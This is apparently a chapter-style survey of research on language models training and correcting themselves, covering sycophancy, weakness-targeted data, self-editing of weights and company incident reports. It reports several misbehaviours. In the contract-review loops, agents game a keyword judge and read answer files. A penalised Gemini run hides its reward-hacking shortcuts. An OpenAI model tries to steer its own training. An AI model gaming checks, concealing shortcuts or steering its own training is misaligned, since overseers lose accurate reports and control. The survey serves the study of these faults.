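GPT-3.5 tends to pick whichever answer a user suggests, and then to write reasoning that supports it without mentioning the suggestion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used the model's own answers to train this habit away:

1. The model answers a question that contains no suggestion.
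2. A program adds a suggestion to the question, such as a remark that the answer might be B. It picks the suggested option at random, so the suggestion is sometimes right.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to respond to the altered question with its answer to the original one.

The sycophantic model would learn to answer that Australia's capital is Canberra even when a user suggests Sydney, because that is its answer when nobody makes a suggestion. The method needs no answer key because it trains the model on its own answers. The suggestions also need to be random, because if they were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user proposes.

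Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 of these examples, mixed with its own responses to general instructions. As a control, they trained another copy on the model's own answers to questions without suggestions. They measured bias as the increase in how often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it that way. The training covered only suggested answers, but the tests included eight other biases and used different sets of questions. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

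| What pushes the model towards a wrong answer | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests it (the trained bias) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An example in the prompt has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt contains a flawed argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order of two answers being compared | 51 | 48 | 49 |
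| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Consistency training reduced the trained bias by 86% and the untrained biases by an average of 37%. The control reduced them by 28% and 12% respectively, so most of the benefit came from pairing the questions rather than from self-training. When the training used one wording of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the untrained biases fell by only 20%.

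The failure on answer order matters for self-training because some training loops have a model compare its own answers. Chua and colleagues measured this bias by swapping two answers and counting how often the model's verdict changed. They suggest that it is harder to remove because the prompt contains no misleading text for the model to learn to ignore.

Consistency training also preserves any mistakes in the original answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when nobody suggests an answer. If the training works perfectly, the model will get the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong when a user does suggest one, even if the suggestion is correct. Chua and colleagues always pushed the model towards wrong answers in their tests, so their results don't show how much accuracy it loses by ignoring correct suggestions.

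Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from Google. It reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on MMLU, and it raised the accuracy of the two largest Gemma models by about two standard errors. But the users in the training examples always preferred a wrong answer, so the models may partly have learned to avoid the user's choice. Testing them on MMLU questions without a user's suggestion wouldn't reveal that.

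Irpan and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on answers GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier experiment. This worked less well than using each model's own answers, except that the two methods tied on sycophancy for the smallest model. But GPT-3.5 was an older, weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show whether answers from an equally good outside model would have worked too.

A second version of the method uses no answers. It trains the model's activations on a question with a suggestion to match those on the same question without one, over the text that ends both prompts. This reduced sycophancy about as much as the first version. Before this training, Irpan and colleagues had tried copying activations from the prompt without the suggestion to the prompt with it in the smallest Gemma model. The share of questions on which the model resisted the suggestion rose from 49% to 86%, so it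 could already answer less sycophantically when its activations no longer reflected the suggestion.

Both versions use the model's behaviour on the plain prompt as the standard. If that behaviour is biased, the training could spread the bias to other prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports that Africa and Mani found consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

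In all of these experiments, people chose the bias and wrote the misleading prompts. The model supplied better answers, but it didn't have to identify its own sycophancy.

### Faults that a failure record names

A developer who doesn't know which faults to target can use the model's failures to identify them. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a model briefly with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers, and recorded its accuracy on each problem in every pass through the data. They counted a problem as a weakness if accuracy never reached 50% and was trending downwards. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 1,905 of 17,545 problems met both conditions.

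Other models then produced the new training material. Llama 3.3 70B listed the concepts behind the failed problems and combined them to write new problems, with more in the categories where failure was most common. Llama and a large Qwen model checked the problems' quality, and a model trained for reasoning supplied the answers. Liang and colleagues selected 40,000 of the new problems that the model in training could solve some of the time.

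A model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts earn the same reward, but new problems on the same concepts can give it some successes to reinforce. For example, if the sycophantic model always gave in to users who insisted on Sydney, it might still learn from users who only hinted at a wrong answer.

Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was higher after training on the new problems than after further training on the original ones, by 2.5 percentage points for a three-billion-parameter model, 10.0 for a seven-billion-parameter one and 7.7 for the largest. To test whether the failure record mattered, Liang and colleagues also took 40,000 extra problems from an existing collection, chosen either at random or by their similarity to the failed ones. The similar problems worked better. But the model also mastered the random problems sooner, and in a separate experiment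 harder problems produced longer-lasting gains. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from difficulty alone rather than from matching the model's particular weaknesses.

Liang and colleagues call the method "self-aware", but an answer key and a program found the model's weaknesses. They also had one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, carry out the whole procedure, including writing the problems and supplying the answers. Its average accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 57.8%. On AIME, accuracy over 32 attempts fell from 21.6% to 19.8% for the 2024 problems and from 22.3% to 17.8% for the 2025 problems, although single-attempt scores did not change.

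Liang and colleagues think AIME scores fell because the original training problems were already well suited to that competition. They also found that the model was lenient towards the problems it wrote, rating more of them "perfect" and fewer "bad" than the outside models did theirs. Many were also too easy, since the model solved nearly half of them on every attempt. The larger gains came from models of other sizes, so it isn't clear how much this model lost by working alone.

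In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to direct self-training towards weaknesses. After they trained Llama 3 8B on questions drawn from its own output, it improved at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, but got worse at some weak ones, such as algebra. Without such direction, a model tends to write questions about what it already does well.

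The KITE method borrows a statistical technique from educational testing. Each question has a list of the skills it requires, and the technique uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills the model lacks. For example, if a model can do algebra and read timetables but fails most questions about percentages, the estimate for percentages will be low. The model then writes new questions that target its weak skills, and GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, checks the answers. In each round, a fresh copy of the original model trains on all the data collected so far.

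After five rounds, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on four tests rose from 43.5% to 45.2%, compared with 44.6% for training only on the initial human data. Without the skill estimates, the average fell to 43.2%, so the diagnosis seems to have turned a small loss into a small gain. But Luo and colleagues did not repeat the diagnosis afterwards, and the averages alone don't show whether the weak skills improved.

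KITE also uses the model's uncertainty to choose among the new questions, which could make a bias harder to correct. It favours questions on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately. It usually skips questions on which they all agree, because these are either easy for the model or ones it gets confidently wrong. A model that always answers "Sydney" would therefore get little practice on the cases where its bias is strongest.

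### When the same failure has different causes

According to the theory in an earlier section, a self-model must identify the cause of an error as well as its location. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, tested this on gaps in a model's knowledge. They had a four-billion-parameter Qwen model learn facts from documents and examined its wrong answers. When the model couldn't recall a fact, it could still pick it out of several options 37.8% of the time. When it failed a question that required applying facts, it could neither recall nor recognise the relevant facts in 29.1% of cases, but in 13.3% it recalled all of those tested. The model needs to be taught the facts it could neither recall nor recognise, but may need practice in using those it recalled.

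If two causes have no best remedy in common, a rule that looks only at the failure can't choose the best one for both. Jiang and colleagues' method therefore tests whether the model can recognise, recall and use what it has learned, and picks the type of training accordingly. After each update it tests the model again. They compared several ways of choosing the training, using 600 questions about a company's safety and compliance documents:

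| Basis for choosing the training | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.3 |
| No choice (all the training data at once) | 50.5 |
| Where the model fails | 53.8 |
| Where it fails and a single diagnosis of its knowledge | 39.0 |
| Where it fails and a new diagnosis after each update | 58.9 |

An outdated diagnosis was much worse than none. This may be because a model's problem can change without any visible improvement. Of the pieces of knowledge that the model couldn't apply either before or after the first update, it could recall all the tested facts for 12.2% before the update and 40.9% after. More lessons on the same facts would have done little for the pieces it could already recall in full.

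The lead of about five points over knowing only where the model fails is less secure because the test was small. The diagnosis also describes the model's knowledge as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find the right remedy for each failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, wrote the test questions, and the procedure derived the diagnosis from the results, so the model didn't make the diagnosis itself.

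### Faults that the model names

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, in which a model writes its own fine-tuning data and chooses settings for the update, together called a "self-edit". According to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reinforcement learning first trains the model to write useful self-edits, and ordinary fine-tuning then applies them. A model could learn which kinds of data tend to help without being able to describe its own faults.

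The same 2026 paper goes further by letting a model change its weights directly. The researchers used Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, and blocked it from using any form of training. A session in their main experiment works as follows:

1. The model answers 256 practice problems in mathematics. A program grades the answers and reports how many were right, how many ran out of tokens, and how many of those ended in repetition.
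2. The model studies its graded answers. It can also run code to inspect its weights, and ask for its activations on texts of its choice.
3. It writes a short program that changes some of the weights.
4. It tests the change by having the edited and unedited versions answer the same practice problems with the same random seeds. It then keeps, revises or drops the edit.
5. The model can repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to three hours, with at most 20 runs of the network.
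6. If it still has an edit it wants to keep, the researchers' software tests that edit once on 256 reserved problems that the model can't see. The model gets the result and decides whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

The researchers ran eight sessions and tested every submitted edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The unedited model was right 57.2% of the time. The model withdrew in five sessions, three times because it had found nothing worth keeping and twice after a gain of only 0.2 points on the reserved problems. The edits from the other three sessions raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the 0.5-point gain could have been due to chance.

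The model in use improved with each submitted edit because the gains happened to come in rising order. This is not evidence of compounding improvement, since every session started from the original weights. Each new edit was compared on the reserved problems with the original model instead of the latest one, so a later edit could have replaced a better earlier one.

The model's best edit was to raise one setting by the same amount in all 48 layers that have it. The setting affects how quickly a layer discards earlier information. According to the model's explanation, the change made the layers forget faster, so long reasoning was less likely to get stuck. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose.

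### What the model had to know about itself

This fault was unusually easy to diagnose. In an earlier session with the same limit on answer length, 80.5% of the model's first answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those that finished were right. The unfinished answers were too long, and none had got stuck in repetition. With a limit four times as high, the model reached the correct result on some problems but then failed to stop, and on one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times. In either case, the model didn't have to recognise that a belief was wrong, and the report it received at the start of the session had already described how its answers were failing.

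The sessions also depended on outside checks. As in self-verification training, answers were marked against an answer key. Results on the reserved problems also led the model to withdraw two edits that its own tests had favoured.

Smaller models from the same family show what can go wrong without a good test. The researchers gave them an earlier version of the task, which had no check on reserved problems:

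- The two-billion-parameter model never edited itself. Nine in ten of its attempts to run code failed, and it described itself as having no weights that it could change.
- The four-billion-parameter model tested its edits 17 times. The edited version solved nothing in any of these tests, while the original solved 40–50% of the problems. It kept adding changes anyway and withdrew them only at the end.
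- The nine-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any loss.

The researchers conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The evidence is thin, because each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. Given the same task and answer-length limit, the largest model also withdrew its edit. It submitted its first successful edit when a shorter limit allowed it to run more tests, and that edit raised accuracy on new problems by only 1.1 points.

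The researchers also gave the 27-billion-parameter model a damaged copy of itself, in which they had replaced eight rows of one weight matrix with random noise. They told it only that some values were corrupted. The model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical one in each matrix, which was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 162 in any other. It then capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix and in 19 undamaged ones. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

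This is a real diagnosis, but it required no privileged access. The undamaged model was inspecting a separate set of weights, and any model able to run the same code could have found the unusual matrix. In the other sessions, the model received activations from a tool as numbers, which any other model could also have read. The researchers cite a blog post in which a much stronger model traced a smaller model's repetitive loops to one direction in the smaller model's activations and removed that direction from two layers.

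A direct test would have two equally capable models each try to improve both sets of weights, using the same graded answers and tools. If each model improved its own weights more than the other model did, self-knowledge would probably be helping. The researchers made no such comparison. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, an outside analyst predicted models' behaviour from their records better than the models themselves did, so there is little reason to assume that a model would be the best editor of its own weights.

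For a bias such as sycophancy, the choice of problems may matter more than the choice of editor. The practice problems, reserved problems and main evaluation were all mathematics without users' opinions, so an edit that made the model more sycophantic could have passed every test. To use the method against sycophancy, a developer would have to identify the fault beforehand and include problems in which some users are wrong and others are right, with correct answers for both.

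## Observations from AI products and development pipelines

A model can pass every test in an experiment and still show a fault in everyday use. Suppose a chat model flatters users in a particular way in one answer out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including a case, while a million answers in everyday use will include about 100. Companies that run popular models can therefore show that a habit occurs in everyday use, even when it is too rare for most experiments to catch.

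Finding the cause of a change in a model's behaviour is harder than detecting it, because a developer may change several things between releases, including the model's size, its training text, the human ratings and the amount of its own output it learns from. If the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 30%, outsiders who see only the two finished models can't tell which change was responsible. The developer may have the records to trace it, so the most informative accounts come from the companies, though outsiders can rarely check them.

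### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that the words clustered in conversations where the user had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Those conversations produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word came up about 78 times as often per response as elsewhere.

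The habit began with a reward that OpenAI used in reinforcement learning to give the Nerdy personality a playful style. The reward unintentionally favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, which tended to score higher than other answers to the same task in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

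OpenAI also describes a self-training loop that could have spread the habit further. The model mentioned goblins more often because the reward favoured them, and some of its outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and an unexpected number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

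This is good evidence that a biased reward can affect a model's behaviour well outside the setting the reward was meant for. The evidence for the loop is weaker. The fine-tuning data contained outputs with the habit, so the next model could have learned it from them, but OpenAI does not estimate how much of the increase came that way. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their fine-tuning data include the affected outputs.

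OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, it also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Filtering by word suits this habit because it involves particular words, although most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. Flattery would be much harder to filter this way because it has no fixed vocabulary.

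Google's experience suggests that filtering can fall short even when developers know what they are looking for. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend this claim to other companies' models. Yet the team's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, and discusses seven possible explanations. The traits examined include negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

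### Whether biases grow with each release

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) makes the broader claim that many biases are increasing with each new generation of models. The paper is a commentary that cites five studies but gives no figures for this increase. In one of the studies, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. Several widely used models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs, to convict them and to sentence them to death. The other four studies concern hidden associations with social groups, judgements of character from faces, and biases that models develop towards groups they have never encountered.

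None of this establishes self-training as the cause. The commentary's more detailed description of hidden biases, which cites Hofmann and colleagues and one other study, refers to them growing "as models scale". A larger model may be more biased than a smaller one without having trained on the smaller one's output. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers outside the major companies did nearly all of this work, without access to training data.

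They explain the hidden biases differently, arguing that training on human preferences teaches a model to give the unbiased answer when someone asks about a group directly, but leaves a biased association that still influences its decisions. If so, a developer who only asks the model about its views will conclude that training has removed the bias.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a feedback loop that runs through people. In hiring experiments they cite, participants who worked with a moderately biased model adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest that such decisions then enter the text and feedback used to train the next model. The experiments support the first half of this loop. Testing the second half would require tracing the decisions into a later model's training data and measuring their effect.

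They ask companies to keep old models available and to give researchers copies saved at successive stages of training, so that researchers can separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and human feedback. People in the industry have begun working on ways to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

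### A wrong label in a contract-review loop

In the next case, the developer could see what had gone wrong because the loop changed a prompt rather than the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automated improvement loops, mostly for reviewing contracts. An agent answers a set of test cases, and a judge model marks its answers, often against labels from human reviewers. Other models diagnose the failures and rewrite the agent's instructions, and the loop keeps the new version if the score does not drop.

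Because of a bug, the program that imported the reviewers' labels marked a clause as compliant whenever its record lacked a certain string, even if the reviewer's written comment described a violation. In one case, the agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked tax clauses required by the law of its jurisdiction, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong. The loop then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

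The error came from the labels, which were supposed to be the outside check, and not from the judge's own biases. It was a bias rather than noise because the missing string always produced the same wrong label, "compliant". The deleted rules were in plain English, so a person could read the old prompt and put them back. This would not have been possible if the loop had trained the agent's weights on the same labels.

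Wahi's loops also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. One judge, meant to check whether an agent's reasoning agreed with a human reviewer's, gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The loop had the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent any better at finding defects. In another case, agents discovered files containing the expected answers and scored 100% on a test where they scored 68.1% without using the files.

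Wahi's remedy is to treat the judge as an adviser and give the final say to fixed rules:

- Agents run without file access, so they can't look up the answers.
- The models that diagnose failures, write changes and review them can't apply any change themselves.
- A program rejects a change if it makes too many edits, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the format of the prompt. The reviewing model can't overrule it.
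- Where there are enough test cases, the loop sets some aside and never shows them to the models that write the changes.
- Some tests include a "canary", a case that no honest agent can pass. A perfect score then triggers an investigation.

Over roughly 50 rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of these, but they lowered the agent's score when the loop tested them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The checks offer less protection against wrong labels, because scores on both the training and reserved cases depend on the same imported labels. Comparing a sample of labels with the reviewers' written comments would be a more direct safeguard.

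Wahi also tried to correct a judge that was known to rate code too generously. It had praised one library's error handling as "defensive" when the code silently discarded every error. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions, including stricter definitions aimed at leniency, never raised its exact agreement with the reference scores above the initial 46.3%. Having it write its reasons before the score, instead of after, raised agreement to 51.9%. This is suggestive at best, because the gain over the starting point amounts to three of the 54 code directories tested, and a model had supplied 39 of the reference scores. Still, Wahi knew the direction of the bias and couldn't remove it by describing it in the judge's instructions.

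### When admitting an error is costly

A model's written reasoning is one of the few places where its faults may show without anyone asking about them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that made this reasoning less informative. A penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

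According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) on LessWrong, the run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% figure refers to words associated with shortcuts, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by that same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, there would be 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would rise from about 11 to about 46. Someone who relied on the model's reasoning to spot shortcuts would find 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and conclude that the problem was shrinking. Counting suspicious words would be even more misleading.

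In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts. It doesn't show whether the penalty also contributed to the rise in shortcuts, which reinforcement learning can produce by itself.

The same thing could happen in a self-training loop that uses a model's admissions to remove its errors. Suppose the sycophantic model writes 1,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong, and in 100 of those the reasoning includes an admission of flattery. If a developer discards those 100 and trains on the rest, the error rate in the data falls from 40% to 33%, but the data still contain 300 errors and no longer contain any admissions. A model trained on this data will flatter a little less often and stop mentioning it, so the developer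 will have almost nothing to filter in the next round.

Penalising the admitted errors would also encourage the model to stop admitting them, as the Center for AI Safety warns about confessions. That incentive disappears if an outside check finds all 400 errors and training penalises each of them equally. When the developer can't check everything, admissions can still show where to look, and training could keep the admission while replacing the answer that follows it. Another way to preserve admissions is to reward them separately, as OpenAI did.

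Developers can also unknowingly let rewards influence a model's reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such accidents ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such exposure makes the reasoning a less trustworthy record of the model's faults, though it doesn't necessarily mean that the reward punished honesty, as the reward in Google's run did.

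### A model that considers its own training

A model might also try to influence what it learns. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI reports that during reinforcement learning, one of its models sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked OpenAI to exclude an output from training or give it a negative reward.

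Requests like these come closer than the earlier experiments did to a model using knowledge of its own tendencies to steer its training. The sycophantic model could request that its developer leave an answer in which it gave way to a user out of training. But it would have to recognise the answer as a fault, and if it treated agreement as politeness, it might request the removal of its firmest corrections instead. The developer would have to check a sample of the answers the model requested to leave out and a sample of the rest, as with answers that a model flags as doubtful.
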